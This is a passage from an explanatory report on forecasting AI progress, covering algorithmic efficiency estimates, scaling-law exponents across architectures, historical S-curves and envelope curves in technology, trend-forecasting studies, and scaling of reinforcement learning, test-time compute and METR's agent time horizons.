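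The higher figure may be too high. Whitfill (2025), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, argues that efficiency and compute have historically risen together, and that correcting for this could lower the estimate about tenfold. The disagreement is much wider at small scale. Multiplying the measured 7.9-fold gain by generous allowances for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models (transformers that use only some of their parameters on each token) gives a total gain of about 76-fold.

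Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of better data and better model recipes. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data improved results as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of better recipes as much as multiplying it by 3.7. Every recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, was a transformer, so the factor of 3.7 measures refinements to one architecture.

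Together the two improvements came to about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is again less than the product of the separate gains (12.0 times 3.7, or 44-fold). Patel and Han describe the effects of data and model as mostly independent because adding them explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but effects that add in test scores need not multiply in compute. They also doubt that careful filtering matters as much for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They think newer recipes were valuable mainly because they allowed very large training runs to proceed without breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect.

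All these estimates depend heavily on definitions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions could change some of them nearly tenfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three figures that seem to agree, including Amodei's guess of fourfold a year and the estimate from Ho and colleagues. It argues that two concern the cost of training, while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

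Estimates of efficiency growth can depend as much on the choice of baseline as on the choice of data. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year but no new algorithms. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

The "effective compute" calculation that Genewein and colleagues use multiplies growth in spending, hardware and algorithmic efficiency. If a large part of the algorithmic gain appears only because budgets grow, these factors are not independent, and a slowdown in spending would also slow measured algorithmic progress. Forecasters who expect both cheap training and rapid algorithmic progress would be counting on gains that may never appear at small budgets.

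### Do the exponents come from the data?

Several researchers doubt that architecture affects exponents much. Gundlach and colleagues cite two experimental studies that found little change in exponents across architectures or optimisers: *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (Hestness and colleagues, 2017) and *Data scaling laws in NMT* (Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which concerns machine translation. They also cite a contrary result from Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs in modelling speech sounds.

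If the training data determined the scaling exponents, forecasters could worry much less about a new architecture replacing today's. Any architecture that learned from the same text would improve at about the same rate, and a better one would bring a single, constant gain. One popular theory supports the idea that the data determines the exponents. Word frequencies and many other features of text follow power laws, and in simple mathematical models of learning, a power law in the data produces a power law in the loss.

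Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested that theory using walks on a random graph, a network of 8,192 points joined by about 50,000 random links. Each walk moved from point to point by choosing a random neighbour, and small transformers predicted the next point from the list of those visited. Neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed one, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. So power laws in the data can't be the whole explanation.

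The same team then varied the complexity of the text. When they trained two-layer transformers on artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before, the exponent for model size was 0.98. It was 0.55 on text generated by a one-layer transformer and 0.50 on text generated by a two-layer transformer. Real web text, with the same settings, also gave about 0.50. The exponent for data changed much less, from 0.55 to 0.41. This is good evidence that the training data affects how quickly a model improves with size.

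The exponent seems to depend on the training method as well as the data. On the same real text, it was 0.50 in runs that used maximal update parameterisation, a rule for adjusting a network's starting values and learning rates to its width, and about 0.35 in runs that used the standard rule. The two sets of runs also differed in batch size and passage length, and Barkeshli and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They also suggest that the power law in model size might disappear if someone found the best possible training procedure for each model size, because small models often fail to learn things that they have the capacity to represent.

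All of these models were transformers, so the experiments cannot show whether an LSTM would have had the same exponents, but they do show why exponents from different papers are hard to compare. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their transformer, while the equivalent figure from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different text and a different tokenizer, is 0.154. That difference between transformers is more than twice the gap between the transformer and the LSTM. Only comparisons that use the same data can isolate the effect of architecture.

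### Measured curves for today's alternatives

Most current alternatives to the transformer try to replace attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones. Attention's computation grows with the square of the passage's length. A recurrent network such as an LSTM instead updates a fixed-size summary of the text at each token, so its computation grows in proportion to the length. State-space models such as Mamba are a newer kind of recurrent network, with a simpler update that computers can calculate for many tokens at once. Hybrid models use attention in some layers and recurrence in others.

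*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the most direct comparison. It fitted the Chinchilla formula to a transformer, a purely recurrent design called GDN and a hybrid of the two, all with the same training data, optimiser settings and evaluation. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable. The hybrid had a clearly lower B, the coefficient of the data penalty B/D^β, so it needed less data and less compute than the transformer at every scale.

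Small exponents magnify the effect of lowering a coefficient. With the published Chinchilla value of β, 0.28, a 10% lower B would let a model of any size reach the same data penalty with 31% fewer tokens.

Small differences between exponents may still have gone undetected, but they would matter little for a while. If one architecture had a compute exponent of 0.150 and another 0.155, their relative efficiency would change by only about a quarter as compute grew a thousandfold.

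*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compared the xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, with the transformer. For a given amount of training computation, the best xLSTM had more parameters than the best transformer but used a similar number of training tokens. When performance was plotted against model size for these best models, both architectures fell close to a single line, so a parameter improved performance about as much in either design. The xLSTM performed better because it used less computation to combine information across tokens, which left more for parameters. This advantage should be larger for models that train on long passages, because the computation attention requires rises with the square of the passage length.

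Shen and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a similar result across a wider set of designs. They trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters whose computation grows in proportion to passage length, and found that these scaled broadly like transformers, according to *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026). The 2026 paper applies the same method to recurrent models whose units communicate in discrete spikes, a design intended for brain-like chips. Its researchers know of no earlier study of how best to divide compute between model size and data when training spiking language models from scratch.

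These results suggest that recurrence did not cause the old LSTM's poor exponent, since GDN is also recurrent and its exponents matched the transformer's in a controlled comparison. The cause may have been something more specific, such as the way the LSTM updates its memory, or the gap at 20 million parameters may be a poor guide to larger models. Either way, the newest evidence favours the view that the leading architectures differ by a constant factor rather than in their exponents. But researchers chose these designs because they already worked well, so the evidence can't establish that every workable architecture would share the same exponent.

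The evidence also comes from models much smaller than the largest ones. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) covers transformers, Mamba models and hybrids of up to 3 billion parameters, trained at five compute budgets between 2 × 10^19 and 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Chinchilla, from 2022, used about 1,500 times as much compute as the largest of those runs.

Diffusion language models are a less clear case of a changed architecture. They start from noise or blanks and refine many tokens together over several passes, instead of predicting the next token. The network can still be a transformer, so the main change is to the training objective. Training usually gives only an upper bound on the loss, whereas a next-token predictor's loss can be computed exactly, so two curves on the same chart may not measure quite the same thing. A fair comparison requires a common measure, such as performance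 on tasks, which is only loosely related to loss.

### Why large tests are rare

In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even though a rival may be better. Nearly all large models train on graphics processors, which work fastest when multiplying large blocks of numbers at once. A transformer suits them because it can process every token of a training passage in parallel. An LSTM has to finish one token before starting the next, which leaves much of the chip idle.

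A scaling law measured in FLOP doesn't capture training time. Two models can use the same number of operations while one takes several times as long to train. Engineers can also improve the favoured design in ways the law doesn't capture. For example, Gundlach and colleagues note that FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, interviewed Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, who described how the transformer's advantage can reinforce itself. Transformers work, so hardware manufacturers build in support for them, which makes them more dominant and alternatives harder to explore. Rush thought this was bad in the long run but perhaps the quickest way to larger models. He also pointed out that a very large training run takes years to plan, while the team assembles the compute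 and builds the software, so few teams will risk one on an unfamiliar architecture.

Combined with unequal exponents, this can keep better methods from being recognized. The hypothetical method above looked worse than the old one at 10^18 FLOP and overtook it only beyond 10^21. A university group might find it but could rarely afford a test large enough to show its advantage, and a company that could afford the test would have only discouraging small-scale results to go on. Gundlach and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their experiments, and add that limits on compute could therefore slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use. Small recurrent and hybrid models already match or beat transformers in several of the studies above, so their main obstacle is instead the cost of moving everything else over to them.

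### A wager on the transformer

Rush has made a public bet on this question with Jonathan Frankle, who was then at Harvard. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" on most benchmarked language tasks, and Rush bet against it. *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market about the bet, quotes the proposition.

Rush told Potts he had two reasons for making the bet. He was interested in S4, an early state-space model that was doing well on various tasks. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in their first five years, and concluded that nothing important had changed in the core design. Code from 2017 was still close to what people used. That fits the later finding that post-2017 changes hardly moved the scaling exponent. Rush wanted to believe that someone in a lab with a small budget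 could still invent something radically different, but with about 1,500 days left, he said he expected to lose.

People could disagree about what counts as "Transformer-like". According to a commenter on Manifold, Rush still counts a mixture-of-experts model as a transformer if its experts are transformers. Rush told Potts that he wasn't sure about a diffusion model built mostly from attention blocks, and would have to discuss it with Frankle. Another commenter asked about hybrids such as Jamba. These may be the most likely cause of a dispute over the bet, because a hybrid could lead most benchmarks while using attention in only a minority of its layers.

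The bet was still open in October 2026, with less than three months left. In April, traders on Manifold gave Frankle a 64% chance of winning. Late in 2025, 19 forecasters had given transformers a 98% chance on a separate Metaculus question with nearly the same wording, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), which resolves on 2 January 2027. Both groups are small. One trader had stopped betting against transformers because he expected researchers to focus on reinforcement learning instead of new architectures. If Frankle wins, the transformer will have kept its lead, but perhaps partly because few people seriously tried to replace it.

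## Do technologies advance through successive curves?

If transformers stop improving, another technology may replace them, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and AI may keep progressing at much the same pace. Forecasters who extend a trend beyond the limits of any one technology are relying on such replacements. They usually picture a series of S-curves, in which each technology improves slowly at first, then faster, then levels off near a limit. The overall trend across the series is called an envelope curve. Economists and historians have looked for such curves in aircraft engines, disk drives, lamps and computers.

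### Early data and the ceiling

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here y is performance at time t, and K is the ceiling. The constant r is the growth rate while performance is far below the ceiling, so r = 0.5 per year means growth of about 65% a year. The midpoint t0 is when performance reaches half the ceiling and the curve is steepest.

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the curve almost coincides with a pure exponential, x = K·e^(r(t − t0)). Dividing one by the other gives

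y/x = 1/(1 + e^(r(t − t0))) = 1 − y/K

The percentage by which the S-curve falls below the exponential therefore equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, it is only 5% below the exponential.

The exponential also has the same path for many combinations of K and t0, because a higher ceiling can offset a later midpoint. Suppose r is 0.5 per year for two technologies, one with a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint in year 20, the other with a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint in year 24.6. When the first reaches 5.0, the second is at 5.24, and ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. About six years later, they are at about 50 and 91. The difference is clear by then, but the first technology has already reached half its ceiling.

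Scaling laws have a similar problem, although they plot loss against resources instead of performance against time. The two Chinchilla fits give different values for the irreducible loss, even though they are based on hundreds of training runs.

### Why engineers change technologies

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, made the S-curve popular among managers with his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort companies had put into it. Early effort achieves little because engineers are still learning the basics. Progress then speeds up, and finally slows as the technology nears a physical limit. A rival technology has its own curve, which may start lower but have a higher limit. In one of his examples, rayon replaced cotton in the cord that strengthens tyres, nylon replaced rayon, and polyester replaced nylon. Foster thought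 established companies tend to keep investing in the old technology for too long, which gives newcomers an advantage.

A technology's curve can look different when performance is plotted against time rather than effort. If companies stop working on a technology, its performance can level off over time even though more effort would still improve it.

The economist Giovanni Dosi explained in 1982 why progress tends to keep to one path for long periods. He defined a technological paradigm as a shared approach to a chosen set of problems, based on particular scientific principles and materials. A technological trajectory is the path of ordinary improvement within a paradigm. The paradigm directs engineers towards some improvements and makes them overlook others, so work along a trajectory is cumulative and fairly predictable. A new paradigm depends on scientific discoveries, economic conditions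 and institutions willing to support it, and the old trajectory alone gives little basis for predicting any of these.

*Technology Evolution* (2001), which cites Dosi, argues that most research on technological change focuses on supply and neglects demand. What customers will pay for also affects which improvements companies attempt.

Engineers sometimes know that a technology will fail before it does. The historian Edward Constant called this a "presumptive anomaly" in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). In the 1920s, advances in aerodynamics suggested that streamlined aircraft could approach the speed of sound. Propellers would work poorly at such speeds because their tips, which rotate as well as move forward, reach the speed of sound before the aircraft does and create shock waves that waste power. Piston engines were still improving and setting records, but a few engineers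 concluded that very fast aircraft would need something else. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a jet engine in Britain in 1930, and the first jet aircraft flew in Germany in 1939.

A presumptive anomaly is better evidence of a coming change than a flattening curve, because it includes a reason why the technology should fail and the conditions under which it should do so. It still does not show that a replacement is possible, and the theory may be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues found a contradiction among their own scaling laws that was something like a presumptive anomaly, but Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the formulas and kept the transformer.

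### Kurzweil's envelope

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known argument for a dependable envelope curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 "famous calculators and computers" from across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve and that a new one takes over as the old one nears its limit, so overall progress stays exponential.

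By his account, growth was faster than exponential, with speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. He expected three-dimensional circuits to follow.

Kurzweil supported the chart with a short mathematical model. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

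V = c1·W  dW/dt = c2·V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1·c2·W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, both quantities grow faster. But the model has no term for the limit of a technology or the arrival of its successor. It assumes that knowledge always converts into more computing power at the same rate, which is the point in dispute.

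He gave a further reason in *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier: the pressure to find a new technology increases as the limits of the current one become apparent. This is plausible, and the pressure would bring more money and people into the search, but it cannot ensure that a workable alternative exists or that they find it in time.

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier asks whether such trends have predictive value or merely connect "an arbitrary selection of milestones". Choosing famous machines invites that criticism, since a machine often becomes famous by being unusually good for its time. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber could not find the data sources for a later version of Kurzweil's chart. They assembled their own figures and found that computations per dollar had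 kept rising exponentially, so the recent part of the trend seems sound.

The earlier part looks much weaker. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled data on 253 devices and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. In an earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus estimated that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war and that computing power then grew an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. A tenfold gain in a century is about 2.3% a year, whereas Kurzweil's three-year doubling would give a thousandfold gain between 1910 and 1940 alone. Nordhaus includes the cost of labour as well as equipment, which may account for some of the gap.

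New technologies such as mechanical and electromechanical calculators came into use before the war, but growth in those decades was much slower than it later became. The envelope after 1940 is real, but someone who had measured the trend in 1935 would have forecast very slow progress.

Small differences in the measured rate also matter greatly over long periods. Arnold Kling discusses Ilkka Tuomi's argument that the data behind the various versions of Moore's law tend to show a doubling time closer to three years than to eighteen months. Over 30 years, doubling every eighteen months gives a millionfold gain, compared with a thousandfold gain from doubling every three years.

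Whether a trend survived can depend on what is measured. Muehlhauser and Rieber show that processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004, while the number of transistors per chip kept rising exponentially as manufacturers put several processors on each chip. The capacity of DRAM, a common kind of computer memory, quadrupled every three years for two decades. After 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. Hard drives had been getting cheaper for about 30 years when floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011 and prices rose. Analysts who choose a measure after seeing which one kept growing will nearly always find an unbroken envelope.

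### Disk drives and lamps

Christensen, of Harvard Business School, tested the S-curve on the disk-drive industry in two papers published in 1992. In the first, he found that individual components did follow S-curves, but that the curves flattened at different levels in different companies, with some getting far more out of an old component than others. He suggested that forecasting that a technology was maturing could cause it to stall, since a company that believes the forecast has little reason to keep improving the technology.

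His second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), found that newcomers had Foster's "attacker's advantage" in architectural changes, which rearrange a drive's components, but not in changes that introduced a new component. Smaller drives, an architectural change, initially stored less than the larger ones they eventually displaced, so they would have looked like failures on a chart of storage capacity. They sold first to makers of new, smaller computers.

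Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis compared a wider range of technologies in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). According to the usual account, a new technology at first performs worse than the old one, then overtakes it once and ends up performing better. They thought the evidence for this was scattered and some of the definitions were circular. For instance, if a new technology is defined as whatever begins a new S-curve, then technologies follow S-curves by definition. Sood and Tellis instead defined technologies independently of their performance and examined 14 of them in four markets.

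Sood and Tellis found that performance mostly stayed level for long periods and then jumped, rather than following a single S-curve. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once, while the performance curves of others never crossed. In lighting, for example, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas-discharge lamps improved substantially and regained the lead.

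Two technologies can't prove a rule, but the lamps show how easily an observer could mistake a pause in progress for a permanent limit. Recurrent networks, which the transformer displaced, may be a similar case, since modernised versions now match the transformer in small tests. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, Tellis and colleagues later proposed a model called Step And Wait, which predicts jumps and pauses instead of a smooth path, and tested it against older models on 25 technologies.

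### Forecasting from the trend alone

These irregularities would matter less if the long-run trend remained predictable. Two large studies tested its predictability by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened later.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six formulas for predicting progress, measured by cost per unit. Its data cover 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. In one formula, a general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In another, Wright's law, which an engineer proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls as a power of the total number of units produced so far.

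Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 a year. The study forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents. These ranges show the typical error, so costs could plausibly fall outside them.

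The two laws performed about equally well because production usually grew exponentially too. If total production is proportional to e^(gt) and cost to e^(−mt), then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. Similarly, as long as AI training compute grows exponentially, a trend against compute and a trend against time look alike, and they give different forecasts only if spending slows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that Wright's law was only slightly better, and found that when one law erred, the other usually erred in the same direction, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

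Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated progress as a random walk with a steady drift. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year moves the whole future path instead of fading away. For a forecast τ years ahead, made from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error is

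[(m − 1)/(m − 3)]·(τ + τ²/m)

in units of the estimated variance of a single year's change. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift. With m = 5, the expression is 2.4 for one year ahead and 200 for 20 years ahead, so the typical error, its square root, grows about ninefold. Using 16 years of changes instead of five would roughly halve the typical error at 20 years.

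Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs, so they adjusted the model for this. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias, while at longer horizons actual progress was slightly slower than predicted. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

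Their example was the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year. The adjusted model put the most likely price in 2030 at about 18% of the 2013 price. It also gave a roughly 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013, a possibility that simply extending the line would leave out.

These results are the best evidence that trends persist, but they do not measure how reliably new technologies arrive. Most of the records track a product, such as a transistor or a solar panel, and a record continues even when engineers change how they make the product. Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from an early stand-alone one. The transistor's cost therefore kept falling through a change of technology, but the data can't show how many such changes other products needed or how many came late.

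The selection of technologies also favours persistence. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which leaves out products that failed early. Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies that had not clearly improved over their full records, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past would not have known which to drop. Farmer and Lafond report that leaving out various parts of the data made little difference to their basic results. This is reassuring about the 53 technologies, but less so about a technology whose future is unknown.

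AI would also be unusual in the sample because it improves so fast. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster improvement had larger yearly fluctuations. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year on average. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of three a year. That is a measure of compute instead of money, but if the same relation holds, forecasts of AI efficiency should have wider error ranges than forecasts for nearly any technology Farmer and Lafond studied.

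### When the next curve is late

A made-up example with three technologies shows how a trend can look steady even though it depends on new technologies arriving. Each follows the logistic formula with r = 0.35 per year. Their ceilings are 10, 100 and 1,000, and their midpoints fall in years 10, 20 and 30. Buyers always use whichever is best. The last two columns show what happens if the third technology arrives ten years late.

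| Year | First | Second | Third, on time | Best available | Third, ten years late | Best available if third is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.03 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 0.2 | 14.8 |
| 20 | 9.7 | 50 | 29 | 50 | 0.9 | 50 |
| 25 | 9.9 | 85 | 148 | 148 | 5.2 | 85 |
| 30 | 10 | 97 | 500 | 500 | 29 | 97 |
| 35 | 10 | 99 | 852 | 852 | 148 | 148 |

If the third technology arrives on time, the best available performance roughly triples every five years until year 30, which looks almost like a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Performance then starts to fall below that trend because there is no fourth technology. If the third technology is late, performance rises by only about 16% between year 25 and late in year 33, a period in which the trend would have produced a sevenfold gain. Growth then resumes at the old rate, ten years behind schedule.

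In either case, a forecaster in year 20 would see that leading performance had risen from 5 to 15 to 50, and the second technology's curve would look the same. Careful measurement might show that this technology is slowing down, and so nearing its limit, but not whether or when a third will arrive. A trend in performance can therefore outlast the technology that produced it, but that technology's curve doesn't guarantee that it will.

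The useful evidence in year 20 is the rival's performance, which is 29 if the rival is on time and 0.9 if it is late. The history of computing gives some support for looking at the rival. In Nordhaus's data, vacuum-tube machines run from 1942 to 1961 and transistor machines from 1956 to 1979, so the successor was in use for several years before the old technology disappeared. But a rival at 29 would have reached only 3% of its ceiling of 1,000, and its performance so far would look much the same if the ceiling were 10,000. Estimates of when AI might get a successor have to rely on this kind of evidence.

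Sometimes the technology that could start the next curve is not widely adopted. *The Perils of Extrapolation* (Frase, 2011) quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who observed that around 1950 people thinking about the future expected travel to become much faster. They had reason to, since railways, cars, propeller aircraft and jets had each increased its speed in turn. Supersonic airliners followed in the 1970s, but they burned a lot of fuel, their noise restricted where they could fly, and few airlines bought them. Concorde, the last in service, retired in 2003, and most airline passengers still travel at about the speed of the first successful jets of the late 1950s.

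## Has progress in language models already passed from one curve to another?

Language models may already have passed from one curve to another. Developers no longer rely mainly on pretraining, and have also scaled up reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agents (models that use tools and can work on a task for hours). Perhaps pretraining was an S-curve that began to flatten, and reinforcement learning started another. Or perhaps developers have kept the same technology and added stages to its training. The difference matters for forecasts because a trend that needs a new curve every few years will stall if the next one is late.

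### What goes on each axis

For pretraining, the published curve plots loss against training compute, and the loss falls as a power law towards a floor. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for an equivalent curve for reinforcement learning. They plotted a model's pass rate, the share of held-out problems it solves, against the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute, and fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve):

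R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1. It solves 40% of the problems at C_mid and 56% with ten times as much compute. Another tenfold increase adds only about three percentage points.

The ceiling makes reinforcement learning look more limited than pretraining, but much of this comes from the choice of measure. A pass rate can't exceed 100%. And well beyond C_mid, the remaining distance to the ceiling is approximately

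A − R ≈ (A − R0)·(C_mid/C)^B

which is a power law, like the approach of pretraining loss to its floor.

The curve also depends on the model that reinforcement learning starts from. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include this work, reports that model size had the largest effect. Using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, a large mixture-of-experts model matched and then surpassed a dense model with 8 billion parameters.

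In practice, it is hard to tell how near the ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the sigmoid with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The plateau usually appears only at far more compute than most research runs use, so both laws fitted the measurements almost perfectly. Predictions were very reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Forecasters want to extend the law much further, by factors of ten.

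There is less evidence on test-time compute. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute and with the logarithm of test-time compute, but the compute axes had no numbers. Lu notes that researchers have not yet agreed on a mathematical form for either relationship.

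The philosopher Toby Ord used those charts in a 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, to argue that reinforcement learning is an expensive way to improve a model. By his reading, a gain in accuracy that takes 100 times as much test-time compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. He combined this with estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in test-time compute improves a model about as much as a 100-fold increase in pretraining. Reinforcement-learning compute would then have to grow a millionfold to produce the same improvement. Developers could afford the first large increases because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the training budget. Once it costs as much as pretraining, each further tenfold increase is a major expense.

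The best reply to Ord is that the slope isn't fixed. He took it from one early model, and the sixfold saving in the survey shows how much the cost depends on the starting model. Better methods can also move the curve, as they have in pretraining. But early experience gave Ord's view some support. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought greatly expanding reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress that year. He found that progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

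Charts of long-running agents usually put the release date on the horizontal axis. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has also tried putting money there. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which agents tried to shorten the training time of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut it from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour, a figure it calls very uncertain. Agents were better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

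| What developers scale | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Training compute | Loss | Power law falling to a floor |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement-learning compute | Share of held-out problems solved | Sigmoid with a ceiling, or a straight line on a logarithmic axis |
| Test-time compute | Compute per answer | Accuracy on a test | Roughly a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with no agreed formula |
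| Long-running agents | Release date, or money spent | Length of task, or improvement achieved | Exponential over time, with returns on money that fall behind those of human labour |

Joining these curves into an envelope requires a measure that covers models built by all of these methods, because the curves have different horizontal and vertical axes.

### Two aggregate trends

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score by statistically estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. A point on the index has no meaning by itself, but the scores allow old and new models to be compared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

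The rise has not slowed since. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a news report on iXBT, puts Epoch AI's later estimate at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

Progress in Anthropic's models may have sped up more. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance with research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted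 most of the evidence METR found most informative. The result also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could suggest a single jump, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate.

METR's own best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted

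p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of a task rather than how long the model works. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

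In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, which gave a doubling time of 89 days for models' time horizons since 2024. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation (the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values), which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at that rate, so the correction hardly affects the trend.

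A larger problem is that the best models can now do nearly all the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

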